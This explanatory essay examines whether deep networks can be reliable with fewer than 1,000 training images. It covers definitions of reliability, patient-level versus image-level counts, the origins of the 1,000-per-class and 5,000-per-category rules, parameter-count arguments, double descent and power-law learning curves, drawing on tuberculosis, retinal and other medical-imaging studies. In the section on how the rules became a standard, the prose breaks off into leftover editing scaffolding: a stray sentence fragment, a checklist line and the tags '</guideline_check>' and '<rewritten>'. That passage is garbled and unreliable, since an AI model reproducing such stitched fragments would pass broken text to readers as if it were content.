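# Can deep learning be reliable with fewer than 1,000 images?

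## What "reliable" and "fewer than 1,000 images" mean

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. According to the glossary of the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, each layer turns its input into a slightly more abstract representation, and the last layer gives the output. A common design for images is the convolutional network, in which small filters slide over the picture to detect simple patterns such as edges, and deeper layers combine these into larger patterns. Older methods needed a person to decide which features of an image mattered, but a deep network finds them during training from examples that people have labelled.

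In medicine those labels are expensive because a specialist usually has to supply them, and a hospital studying an uncommon disease may have only a few hundred images. Many practitioners believe a deep network needs between 1,000 and 10,000 images before anyone should trust its predictions. But people who repeat this rule often differ on what they are counting and what they would trust the network to do.

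### How a network learns from images

An image classifier takes a whole image and gives a score for each possible class, say 0.83 for tuberculosis. A threshold, often 0.5, turns the score into a yes or a no. A segmenter works pixel by pixel and outlines an object, such as a lung or a tumour. The usual measure of a segmenter is the Dice score, which runs from 0 (no overlap between its outline and a reference outline) to 1 (identical outlines).

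The same X-rays can be used for both classification and segmentation. Jaeger, Candemir and colleagues (2014), in *Two public chest X-ray datasets for computer-aided screening of pulmonary diseases*, released 662 chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and 138 from a screening programme in Montgomery County, Maryland. Of these, 336 of the Shenzhen X-rays and 58 of the Montgomery County X-rays show signs of tuberculosis. Qin, Hu and Jing (2026), in *An ensemble model approach for identifying pulmonary tuberculosis on chest X-ray*, used both collections for classifiers that detect the disease. *Lung image segmentation with improved U-Net, V-Net and Seg-Net techniques* used them for segmenters that outline the lungs.

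A network's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, and there are often millions of them. Training shows the network an image, compares its output with the label, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. Some choices in training are random, such as the order of the images, and a number called the seed fixes them for one training run. In training from scratch, the parameters start at random values. The alternative is to train the network on a large collection first, which is called pretraining, and then reuse what it learned for the task with few labels, which is called transfer learning. A foundation model is a network pretrained on a very large, mostly unlabelled collection so that others can adapt it to many tasks.

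A network with so many parameters and so few images can overfit, which means it fits the peculiarities of its examples instead of the disease. *Deep Learning in Radiology* (Erickson, Korfiatis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a network that has to tell malignant liver masses from benign ones. If most of the malignant masses in a small set of CT scans happen to belong to men, a powerful enough network may detect the prostate and treat it as a sign of cancer. Such a network will do very well on those scans and badly on new patients.

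For this reason developers divide their data. They fit the model's parameters on a training set, use a validation set to choose settings, such as how long to train or which of several networks to keep, and measure the finished model once on a test set. When images are scarce, many developers use cross-validation instead of a single split. They cut the data into, say, five parts and test on each part in turn with a model trained on the other four. These methods work only if there is no leakage, meaning that no information about the test images reaches the model or its designers before the test.

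The word "validation" has two meanings in this literature. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, reviewed 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images that used the word for a step of development. In 118 it meant choosing settings, in 74 it meant the final test, and in 9 it meant both. A third of the 201 had no held-out test data. The tuberculosis study by Qin and colleagues mixes the terms. They monitored their networks during training on what they call the internal test subset, so it served partly as a validation set in the first sense, and their "external validation dataset" is a test set.

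### What counts as 1,000 images

An image count can refer to the whole dataset or to each class, and the gap between the two grows with the number of classes. *Towards Democratising Low-Data Medical Image Classification* (2026) defines its low-label condition as 50 training images per class, or 100 images for a two-class tuberculosis task and 150 for a task with three kinds of skin lesion. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) includes a set of everyday pictures in 200 classes, and its smallest sample from that set is 2,000 images. That is twice the supposed minimum of 1,000 in total, but it is ten images per class, and a rule of "a thousand per class" would require 200,000.

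The same work shows that a study's training set can be much smaller than its full set of images. For a two-class X-ray task, its researchers trained on 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 images and set aside 21,348 for testing. (Repeating the training at several sizes gives a learning curve, which shows performance on unseen images as a function of the number of training images.) Describing the smallest experiment as deep learning with 100 images would be accurate only for the training. A hospital with 100 images in total is in a very different position, because it has to use them for both training and testing.

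A dataset can also have far more images than patients. A widely used malaria collection holds 27,558 pictures of single blood cells, but *MalariaNet* points out that they come from about 200 patient slides. *DUET-Net*, a classifier of brain tumours, uses 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Cells from one slide share the same stain, and slices from one head show the same anatomy, so the hundredth image of a patient adds much less information than the first image of a new patient. If one patient's images are in both the training and test sets, the model is partly tested on patients it was trained on.

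Researchers often leave unclear whether they split their data by patient. In *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental X-ray studies, only four of sixteen publications confirmed that they had. The cleanest arrangement is one image per patient, as in *Application of deep learning methods in the classification of normal and pneumonia lung images*, which used 500 X-rays from 500 patients, split into 350 for training, 75 for validation and 75 for testing.

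The simplest convention is to call a dataset small when it has fewer than 1,000 labelled images in total, and to state when a count is per class or per patient instead. But a dataset that is small for one task may not be small for another. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who do not program, defines "small" relative to the complexity of the data, the network and the task. Erickson and colleagues give a reason why medical images might need fewer examples than photographs. A dog in a photograph may be brown or spotted, near or far, or half hidden behind a chair, whereas a medical image has a known scale and normal anatomy may vary far less.

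### A running example

Suppose a team has 600 chest X-rays from one hospital, one per patient, and half show a disease. The team uses 480 of them to train a classifier and choose its settings, and keeps the other 120 for the test, 60 from each class. The classifier labels 102 of the 120 test images correctly, an accuracy of 85%.

Is it reliable? Someone who asks this may want to know any of five things:

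1. whether the classifier does better than chance;
2. whether it is accurate enough for its intended use;
3. whether the team has measured its accuracy precisely;
4. whether it would come out much the same if the team trained it again on another sample of patients;
5. whether a doctor can trust its answer for one particular image.

A yes to one of these does not bring a yes to the others.

### Five meanings of "reliable"

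**Better than chance.** The classifier got 102 of the 120 test images right, while guessing would get about 60. Accuracy is this easy to compare with chance only because the classes are equal in size. If 90% of the patients were healthy, a program that called everyone healthy would be 90% correct without having learned anything. The AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, avoids this problem. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

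Beating chance isn't enough to make a model reliable, though. One of the networks that Qin and colleagues trained on the Shenzhen X-rays had an AUC of 0.704 on the Montgomery X-rays, which means it tended to score people with tuberculosis higher than people without it. But at the threshold of 0.5, which the researchers used for every model, it missed all 58 people with tuberculosis. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive results that are correct, was therefore 0.000.

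"Reliable" can mean **accurate enough for the use**, which requires somebody to specify the use. WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) sets targets for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. A test used alone should reach at least 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If a second screening test follows, 60% specificity is enough. A cheap test for places that existing tools do not reach may have only 60% sensitivity if it has 98% specificity. WHO calls these criteria indicative, and they come from modelling populations in which as few as 1% of people have tuberculosis.

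VGG19, another of Qin and colleagues' networks, classified 83% of the Montgomery X-rays correctly. Its published scores imply that it detected 46 of the 58 people with tuberculosis (79% sensitivity) and correctly cleared 68 of the 80 without it (85% specificity). At that threshold, it meets none of the three WHO profiles.

The classifier in the running example is 85% accurate, but whether it meets WHO's minimum for a test that works alone depends on which patients it gets right. If its 102 correct answers are 54 of the 60 diseased patients and 48 of the 60 healthy ones, it exactly meets that minimum. If they are 45 diseased patients and 57 healthy ones, it misses a quarter of the diseased patients and meets none of the profiles.

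**Measured precisely.** Testing another 120 patients from the same hospital would probably have given a figure other than 85%. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The team computes the range from its data, using a method that should produce ranges containing the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The actual share is the method's coverage. The range's width depends heavily on the number of test images.

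How precisely a model's performance is measured is separate from how good the model is. With 21,348 X-rays for testing, researchers can measure a network trained on 100 images very precisely, even if it performs poorly. It is also common for a model that may be excellent to have an imprecise score. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of segmentation papers from a large medical-imaging conference in 2023, in which the median sample size was 62.

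**Stable on retraining.** A confidence interval of this kind covers only the uncertainty about one finished model. André and colleagues distinguish this from the uncertainty of the whole training procedure, whose results also vary with the training images, the seed and the settings. A team with 480 other patients would have trained a different classifier, and the two might disagree about many people while getting the same overall score.

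The clearest demonstration comes from outside imaging. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) used a simple regression model to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack from eight facts about each patient. They built the model on the records of 500 people, then rebuilt it on new samples of 500 drawn from those records with replacement. The AUC varied little, with 95% of values between 0.77 and 0.82, but the predictions for individual patients varied widely. One patient's predicted risk of death was 20% in the original model and ranged from about 0 to 80% in the others. With all 40,830 patients in the full dataset, the range for such a patient was 15% to 25%.

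*Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* lists four levels of stability: the average prediction, the spread of predictions, predictions for subgroups and predictions for individuals. A steady AUC does not show that predictions for individuals are stable. Riley and colleagues argue that instability arises with any modelling method, including machine learning.

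**Trustworthy for a single image.** The classifier in the running example is wrong on 18 of 120 images, and a doctor with a new X-ray wants to know whether it is wrong on that one. The score might help, because if a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the images it scores at 0.8 show the disease. But as Riley and colleagues note, a model can be well calibrated over a whole population and badly calibrated within smaller groups of patients.

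Stable results don't show that a model is reliable either. In the liver example, the hospital's malignant cases might come mostly from men because of how other clinics refer patients to it. A model retrained on new patients from this hospital may then learn the same shortcut each time, associating being male with malignancy. Every version of the model would then wrongly classify a man's benign mass as malignant.

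### From one hospital to the next

The evidence for any of the five comes from particular patients and scanners. External validation tests a finished model on data from another site, scanner or period, and the results are often disappointing. *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays* describes a tuberculosis model whose AUC was 0.85 on images from its own dataset and 0.7 on images from elsewhere. All nine of Qin and colleagues' networks scored almost perfectly on their training images from Shenzhen but did worse on the X-rays from Maryland.

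At the second hospital, a model may still rank patients well but give them all lower scores, so that the old threshold misses most of the sick. Or a confidence interval may be narrow and correct for the first hospital but far from the true value for the second. A larger test set from the first hospital would not reveal either problem.

Many developers never check whether their model works on data from other sources. *Generalization Challenges* cites a review of studies on detecting tuberculosis from chest X-rays, in which 80% either trained and tested on the same databases or did not report which databases they tested on. All 600 X-rays in the running example also come from one hospital, so its 85% was measured only on that hospital's patients.

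## Where the figure of a thousand to ten thousand comes from

A team with 600 X-rays will often hear that it needs at least a thousand images, a thousand per class, or perhaps ten thousand. Most of these figures go back to a few sources from 2012 to 2017. The figures are counts of different things, and few of the sources include tests with fewer images.

### A thousand per class

The oldest figure comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet achieved the best results so far in a contest that used part of this collection, and its success set off the current wave of deep learning. *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (Iandola, 2016) gives the size of the training set as 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, or roughly 1,200 per category. This is how many labelled pictures the dataset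 contained, and nobody had shown that a network needs that many.

Yosinski and colleagues studied this in 2014 by retraining AlexNet on subsets with fewer images per category. Iandola reproduces their learning curve. Accuracy rose with the number of images, and going from 1,000 to 1,200 per category still added about one percentage point, so the curve shows no threshold at 1,000. The network also had to distinguish 1,000 categories, whereas a tuberculosis classifier has two.

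The number became a rule in December 2017, when Pete Warden wrote in his blog post *How many images do you need to train a neural network* that 1,000 representative images are needed for each class. People had often asked him, and he was tired of answering "it depends". His evidence was that AlexNet had learned from ImageNet, where most of the classes he had looked at held seven or eight hundred images (the average is higher, as Iandola's count shows). He wrote that this "proves that around 1,000 images is enough".

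If a network learned its categories from about 1,000 images each, then 1,000 images per category can be enough. That doesn't show that 500 would be too few, so it doesn't justify citing the rule as a minimum.

Warden didn't present the figure as a strict minimum. In his experience, training from scratch gets harder in the low hundreds of images per class but sometimes works. With transfer learning, ten or twenty images per class are usually enough if they resemble the pretraining images. He warned that a network pretrained on photographs of everyday objects would need many more examples to learn X-rays or satellite pictures.

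He also stressed the word "representative". An ImageNet model did badly on his robot because the robot's camera distorted the picture and framed objects poorly. The model improved once he retrained it on images from that camera. He ended by advising people with fewer images than the rule suggests to try anyway.

### Five thousand per category

The upper part of the range probably comes partly from the textbook *Deep Learning*. In a passage about how datasets had grown, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) wrote that a network learning from labelled examples will generally reach acceptable performance with around 5,000 examples per category, and that it needs a dataset of at least 10 million to match or exceed human performance. They called this a rough rule of thumb "as of 2016".

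The rule covers deep learning in general, including speech and text, and "acceptable" is vague. It also switches from examples per category to examples in total. For a task with two classes, 5,000 per category means 10,000 images, while Warden's rule gives 2,000. These two figures nearly span the range that practitioners quote, although nobody has documented that the range arose this way.

The figure of 10 million ran into a counterexample within the year.

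### Tens of thousands of abnormal cases

Medical researchers who argue for large datasets often point to work on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes a network developed with 128,175 photographs of retinas. Eye doctors graded each photograph three to seven times. The network reached an AUC of 0.99 on each of two test sets. On the larger set, at one threshold, it detected 97.5% of the cases that needed referral, with a specificity of 93.4%.

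In their discussion, Gulshan and colleagues named two prerequisites for building similar high-performing systems, the first being a development set "with tens of thousands of abnormal cases". The phrase originated there, and people sometimes repeat it as if it applied to all medical deep learning.

They also ran an experiment, training networks on subsets of 208 to 103,698 images and comparing each network's specificity at 97% sensitivity. Performance levelled off at around 60,000 images, of which about 17,000 showed disease that needed referral. So a figure in the low tens of thousands is reasonable for a screening system of this quality on this task.

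The experiment is much less informative about small datasets. The subsets contained 0.2%, 2%, 10%, 20% and so on of the images, so only two had fewer than 10,000 images, one with 208 and the other with about 2,070. The networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, so none of the results are for networks trained from scratch.

Their second prerequisite was that several doctors grade every image used to evaluate a model. When the team kept only one grade per image in its evaluation data, measured performance fell by 36%, but extra grades on the training images did not help.

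As with ImageNet, later authors treated the number of images a team happened to have as the number a network needs, a stricter requirement than the evidence supported. In *ESUR/ESUI position paper*, a document on prostate MRI by European specialists, Penzkofer, Padhani and colleagues (2021) wrote that a network "needed" over 100,000 expertly annotated retinal images to perform at or above the level of clinical experts, and that the same algorithm would not perform as well with fewer. Their description fits the work of Gulshan and colleagues, whose network's performance had already levelled off at 60,000 images.

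If the description is right that this network matched specialists, the textbook's second figure, 10 million labelled images, was far too high. The network trained on about a hundredth of that number, or a little over a tenth counting the ImageNet photographs from its pretraining.

### Ten examples per parameter

A different family of rules comes from statistics. A regression model multiplies each feature, meaning a measurement such as age, by a coefficient and adds up the results, and the modeller needs enough patients to estimate every coefficient. Harrell (2018), a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, cites 2014 simulations by van der Ploeg and colleagues. They estimated that logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, needs 20 events per candidate feature, and that many machine learning methods need 200. An event is a patient who has the outcome being predicted,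 such as death.

Harrell used these figures to criticise studies that feed hundreds of features about a few dozen patients into a learning algorithm. He made an exception for recognising patterns in images and sound, where the signal is strong compared with the noise. A photograph of a cat usually contains everything needed to recognise the cat, whereas predicting who will die within a year is difficult even with error-free records, because much of the outcome depends on things that nobody recorded.

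The rule entered the medical imaging literature without the exception. *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning* (Kohli, Summers and Geis, 2017), a report on a 2016 conference session, describes a "rule of 10" as commonly used. Under this rule, a training set should have ten times as many examples as the algorithm has parameters. The report adds in the same passage that hundreds of cases may be adequate for a tightly focused task and an algorithm with relatively few parameters.

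Sarhan (2021), in *Run length encoding based wavelet features for COVID-19 detection in X-rays*, applied the rule to inputs instead of parameters. A 512 by 512 X-ray has 262,144 pixels, so at ten images per pixel, Sarhan concluded that a convolutional network would need over 2.6 million training images, which was impractical in a pandemic. Sarhan instead offered a method that first compresses each image to 16,384 numbers. By the same rule, this method needs 163,840 images, but Sarhan reported an accuracy of 94% with 176.

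Sarhan also lists 20 earlier systems for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays, most of them deep networks. Their training sets ranged from 40 to 16,756 images, and their reported accuracies ranged from 83% to 99%. Some of these scores may well be too high. But every one of these systems, including Sarhan's, did much better than the rule of ten predicts, and anyone who takes the rule seriously has to explain why.

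### How the rules became a standard

A researcher planning a study has to justify its size to a funder or an ethics committee. Deep learning, unlike drug trials, has no universally accepted formula for calculating that size, so researchers use a rule of thumb.

text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
- The sentences are active and in normal order.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Ungureanu, Marcu and colleagues (2023) show how this happens in *Learning deep architectures for the interpretation of first-trimester fetal echocardiography (LIFE)*, a registered study protocol for a system that recognises standard views of the fetal heart in ultrasound videos. Under "Sample size calculation", they dismiss rules based on the number of parameters as unusable, because a network with many millions of parameters would need tens of samples for each one. They instead cite 1,000 samples per class,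 "as used in the ImageNet dataset", and set a target of at least 6,000 images.

Ungureanu and colleagues planned to use pretrained networks, which Warden exempted from the rule, but his exemption might not apply to ultrasound because it is so unlike ordinary photographs. They also expected to take the 6,000 images from about 300 videos, or roughly 20 frames per video. That is enough images to satisfy the rule, but the number of pregnancies sampled is closer to 300. They intended to check afterwards whether the dataset was large enough by training on subsets of it and testing each model on the same test set.

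Kiryati and Landau (2021), in *Dataset Growth in Medical Image Analysis Research*, argue that reviewers reject papers whose datasets look too small, so the sizes in published papers show what the field expects. They went through all 2,676 papers from the 2011 to 2019 meetings of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing, and found 1,215 that used MRI, CT or functional MRI scans of people. For each paper, they counted all the human subjects, whether used for training or testing.

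| Type of scan | Median subjects per paper, 2011–2014 | Median subjects per paper, 2015–2018 | Yearly growth of the typical dataset, 2011–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 26 | 55.5 | 27% |
| CT | 18.5 | 36 | 30% |
| Functional MRI | 37 | 77 | 32% |

At these rates the typical dataset doubles in under three years. Kiryati and Landau measured growth by the geometric mean, which a few enormous datasets affect less than an ordinary average, and forecast about 187 subjects for an MRI paper in 2021. Individual papers ranged from a single subject to many thousands. These are counts of people, and the number of images may be far higher. Still, in the years when the rules of thumb appeared, the median paper at one of the field's most selective conferences had fewer than 100 subjects.

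If referees do set the standard, it changes with how much data other groups have. Kiryati and Landau describe researchers who are dismayed to learn that a dataset size that was once acceptable no longer meets expectations. A network trained on 60 patients in 2018 didn't become less accurate in 2021 just because competitors had data from 180.

None of the rules is based on a survey of experts. Kiryati and Landau believed theirs was the first attempt to quantify the field's standards for dataset size, and they counted subjects in papers rather than asking for opinions. The claim that "experts agree that you need at least 1,000 images" therefore has no known source.

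Medical datasets now range from about a hundred images to millions. *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy* describes a later retinal system trained on 2.3 million photographs. *A comprehensive review of methods based on deep learning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) covers classifiers for diabetic foot ulcers developed with between 110 and 1,459 images. Retinal screening programmes routinely photograph large numbers of patients, but few clinics have a similar archive of foot photographs.

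The rules give very different answers for the same project. Here is what each would require of the team with 600 chest X-rays, half of them showing disease, if its images measure 512 by 512 pixels and it uses the network that Gulshan and colleagues used, which has 22 million parameters:

| Source | Rule | Requirement for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Warden, pretraining on similar images | 10 to 20 images per class | 20 to 40 images |
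| Warden, general rule | 1,000 images per class | 2,000 images |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | 5,000 examples per category | 10,000 images |
| Gulshan and colleagues | Tens of thousands of abnormal cases | At least 20,000 X-rays with disease |
| Sarhan | 10 images per pixel | 2.6 million images |
| Kohli and colleagues | 10 examples per parameter | 220 million images |

### The argument from parameter counts

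Behind the rules there is also an argument, and it persuades many people who have never heard of Warden or the textbook:

1. A deep network has millions of parameters.
2. A model needs more examples than it has parameters.
3. So a deep network trained on a few hundred images must fail.

The first premise is true of most networks in common use. The second sounds like common sense. A straight line has two parameters, its slope and its height, so it can pass exactly through any two points, even if they are pure noise. A perfect fit to two points is therefore no evidence of a real trend, but a close fit to twenty points is. A commenter on Warden's post made this argument and suggested counting a network's free parameters to estimate how many images it needs.

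Another reader replied with AlexNet, the simplest counterexample. It had about 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images, or 50 parameters per image. The rule of ten would have required 600 million images, 500 times as many as it had. If the second premise were true, AlexNet should have been useless on new photographs, but it worked well enough on them to make deep learning famous.

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, a critical survey of the field, also cites AlexNet to argue that deep learning is "data hungry" and often a poor choice where data are limited. AlexNet did use a great many images, but it is evidence against the claim that a model needs more examples than parameters. A model can benefit from a lot of data without needing that many examples.

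Gulshan and colleagues' network had about 210 parameters per training image. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes a smaller network with 269,722 parameters and 50,000 small training images, or more than five parameters per image.

However, all three networks were trained on at least 50,000 images each. They are counterexamples to the premise as a general law, but we can't conclude from them that 480 X-rays are enough to train a classifier. Testing that requires training networks on a few hundred images, as Cho and colleagues did with CT scans in 2015.

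### Why counting parameters predicts so little

When a network has more parameters than training examples, many settings of the parameters fit the training data perfectly. Some of these settings work well on new data and others work terribly. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* notes that such networks can fit even random labels, which shows that the terrible settings exist. The parameter count therefore shows that a network could overfit, but whether it does depends on which setting training arrives at.

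A model with two parameters and one training example illustrates this. Suppose the model multiplies one input by *a* and a second by *b*, then adds the results. In the only training example, both inputs are 1 and the correct answer is 2. Any *a* and *b* that add up to 2 fit perfectly, including 1 and 1 or 100 and −98. For a new example with inputs 1 and 0.9, the first pair gives 1.9, which is sensible for an example so close to the old one, but the second gives 100 − 88.2 = 11.8.

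Training starts, say, with both parameters at 0 and repeatedly shifts each in the direction that reduces the error. Because the two inputs are equal, both parameters always shift by the same amount and end up at 1. Training never comes near 100 and −98, although that pair fits the data equally well.

Researchers call this implicit regularisation. The training procedure itself makes some solutions more likely than others, and the likelier ones are often simple. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model like this one from zero leads to the smallest parameters that fit the data, but they understand much less about deep networks. Developers also restrain networks deliberately. Gulshan and colleagues stopped training early, when performance on separate images peaked, citing the network's 22 million parameters.

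A related discovery is double descent, which Belkin and colleagues described in 2019. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak roughly where the model is just large enough to fit every training example, then falls again. Textbooks used to teach only the first fall and the rise, which they attributed to larger models overfitting.

The peak is easy to explain in a linear model. With exactly as many parameters as examples, there is normally only one perfect fit, and it has to follow every error in the data, even if that makes it swing wildly. With many more parameters, there are many perfect fits, and training can settle on a smooth one. So having equal numbers of parameters and examples, which the second premise treats as the border of safety, can give the worst results.

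In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) trained heavily overparameterised networks on training sets that ranged in size over several orders of magnitude. They found that training on smaller subsets can make the choice between competing models more reliable. This would be surprising if large networks simply failed when they had too few examples.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to accuracy, even among networks trained on the same data. Iandola points out that designs with more parameters are not necessarily more accurate.

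### The test on small tables

The most direct challenge to the argument is *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, by Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018). They trained large networks, with hundreds of parameters per training example, on 116 datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). The second premise implies that all of these networks should have overfitted badly, but Olson and colleagues found them surprisingly resistant to overfitting.

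They explained this by comparing a network to a random forest, an older method that trains many decision trees on varied samples of the data and combines their answers. Each tree overfits, but the trees make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. How well this works depends on how strongly the errors go together. If the predictions of *K* models each have variance *v*, and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is:

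*r* × *v* + (1 − *r*) × *v* / *K*

Averaging ten models that each have a variance of 1 reduces the variance only to 0.91 if the correlation between them is 0.9, but to 0.19 if it is 0.1.

Olson and colleagues used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to split each trained network into sub-networks whose outputs add up to the full network's output. The sub-networks had low bias, meaning they were roughly right on average, and their predictions were only weakly correlated. On this account, a large network works like a random forest, and extra parameters can help by adding more sub-networks, which act as the trees.

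There are reasons to doubt the explanation. A NIPS referee for *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets* (2018) objected that the method requires the network and its sub-networks to classify every training example correctly, which suits some datasets but would work very badly on others. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) later studied ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, using a simpler type of model that they could analyse mathematically. They found that when every member already has more parameters than training examples, the ensemble does almost exactly as well on new data as one larger model. They didn't examine the sub-networks inside a trained network, but their result suggests that intuitions from random forests may not carry over to overparameterised models.

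The finding itself doesn't depend on the explanation. Networks with hundreds of parameters per example did generalise, whatever the reason.

It's unclear how far this result applies to X-rays, because Olson and colleagues used tables, in which each row is a case and each column is a measurement that someone thought worth recording. An X-ray has hundreds of thousands of pixels, and no single pixel means much. A network for images has to learn which patterns matter, whereas the people who chose a table's columns have already done much of that work. The study shows that small datasets don't have to fail just because networks have many parameters, but it doesn't show that a few hundred images will be enough.

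A model that avoids bad overfitting may still perform worse than other methods. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) reuses 90 UCI tables, each with fewer than 5,000 examples, from an earlier comparison of many classifiers. Random forests came first in that comparison, followed by support vector machines, another older method. The ranking was almost the same on these 90 smaller tables.

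### Early dissent

Some of the people cited in support of a universal minimum were also among the first to object to one. Warden made an exception for transfer learning, Harrell made one for images, and Kohli and colleagues accepted hundreds of cases for a focused task.

Erickson and colleagues, of the Mayo Clinic's radiology department, disputed the rule most directly in 2018. They wrote that people confuse deep learning with big data because early systems for recognising photographs used large training sets, and that it is less clear whether medical images require them. They argued that scans vary less than photographs, and recommended transfer learning and data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images, such as mirrored or slightly rotated ones.

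Like the people who count parameters, Erickson and colleagues warned that general-purpose networks may quickly overfit a small medical dataset and do worse than simpler ones. The foot-ulcer studies partly test this. Zhang and colleagues report that a network designed specifically to tell ulcers from healthy skin, built with 292 images, reached an AUC of 0.961. It did better than AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two general-purpose networks, as Erickson and colleagues would have expected. But it also did better than LeNet, an early network far smaller than AlexNet, so size alone can't explain the result.

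Some researchers disagreed that scans vary so little. Kohli and colleagues had listed chest X-rays and mammograms among the examinations that vary a great deal, because of differences in disease, technique, patients and radiologists' interpretations. Penzkofer and colleagues add that MRI machines and settings vary too, and that augmentation can't supply this variety because a rotated scan still comes from the same patient and machine.

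Both sides have a point, because a scan can be uniform in some ways and varied in others. But uniform images only help if the sign of disease stands out against the remaining variation. An open foot ulcer stands out, while other things a network might look for are much fainter.

Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from small data*, trained networks to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. The signal is very faint, and specialists had until recently thought the task impossible. Retinal photographs are among the most standardised medical images, and the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. With about 2,500 images for training, validation and testing together, the best AUC was 0.72. Earlier researchers had reached 0.97 with about 1.5 million images.

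Berk and colleagues call this "a mere 25% decrease", which understates the drop. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the advantage over guessing fell by more than half, from 0.47 to 0.22. A network therefore did very well with 292 images of feet and rather poorly with over eight times as many images of eyes. They also mention a retinal study with ten classes where accuracy was only 30.5% with 10,000 images, the top of the supposed range. In their view, nobody has worked out how the minimum size of a dataset relates to a network's performance, and a general answer may not exist.

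## How accuracy grows with the number of training images

If deep networks needed some minimum number of images, a learning curve would show accuracy staying poor below that number, jumping near it, and staying good above it. *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data* (Brigato and Iocchi, 2020) measured a curve that crosses both versions of the supposed minimum, 1,000 images in total and 1,000 per class.

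They trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs of animals and objects in ten classes. They started with 10 images per class and doubled the number seven times. One of their mid-sized networks gave these results:

| Training images per class | Training images in total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 31.5% |
| 20 | 200 | 36.2% |
| 40 | 400 | 41.3% |
| 80 | 800 | 47.1% |
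| 160 | 1,600 | 51.9% |
| 320 | 3,200 | 57.7% |
| 640 | 6,400 | 62.8% |
| 1,280 | 12,800 | 67.6% |

Each doubling of the number of training images added between 4.7 and 5.8 percentage points of accuracy. The doublings that crossed 1,000 images in total and 1,000 per class each added 4.8 points. For each run, Brigato and Iocchi took the best accuracy the network reached on the test images, so the accuracies are all somewhat too high, but this is unlikely to have hidden a jump.

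### The power law

Researchers usually describe such curves by the error, meaning the share of wrong answers, instead of the accuracy. The most common formula is a power law with a floor:

error = *a* × *n*^(−*b*) + *c*

Here *n* is the number of training images. The floor, *c*, is the error that remains however many images the team collects. It may come from images that lack the information needed for a correct answer, from wrong labels in the test set, or from a network too limited for the task. The constant *a* sets the size of the error above the floor, which more images can remove, and the exponent *b* sets how quickly that error shrinks as *n* grows.

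The effect of doubling the data depends only on *b*. If *b* is 0.5, each doubling removes 29% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes four times as many images. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, note that most theoretical work predicts a *b* of 0.5 or 1. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on training sets of many sizes, and found that *b* usually lies between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error above the floor takes about seven times as many images when *b* is 0.35, and about 20,000 times as many when it is 0.07.

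They also found that a better network design lowered the whole curve but left its steepness unchanged. So a team with a better design can reach the same accuracy with fewer images, but doubling the number of images helps no more than it would with a weaker design.

In a power law, no number of images is special. Going from 100 to 200 images removes the same share of the error above the floor as going from 10,000 to 20,000. On a chart with linear axes, where the accuracy curve seems to level off depends on where the chart ends. The curve may appear to flatten at around 100 or 200 images if the chart stops at 500, and at around 10,000 or 20,000 if it stops at 50,000.

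A minimum appears only once somebody sets a target. For a target error *E*, rearranging the formula gives the number of images needed:

*n* = (*a* / (*E* − *c*))^(1/*b*)

No number of images is enough to reach a target error at or below the error floor, and a target just above the floor can require an enormous number.

The team with 600 chest X-rays trained on 480 of them and got 15% of its test images wrong. If it doubled its training set to 960 and there were no floor, its error would fall to 11.8% with a *b* of 0.35, but only to 14.3% with a *b* of 0.07. With a floor of 10% and a *b* of 0.35, its error would fall to 13.9%. The team's single measurement fits all three cases equally well, so the team can't use it to predict how much another 480 X-rays would help.

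The closest thing to a threshold is at the start of the curve. Hestness and colleagues describe a region where the training set is so small that the network can do little better than guess, followed by the power law and then the floor. *On the Effectiveness of Neural Ensembles for Image Classification with Small Datasets* (Brigato and Iocchi, 2021) gives an example with photographs of house numbers. With 10 training images of each digit, the networks recognised 14% of the test images, when guessing would get about 10%. With 50 of each, they recognised 82%. Accuracy therefore rose sharply somewhere between 100 and 500 training images in total.

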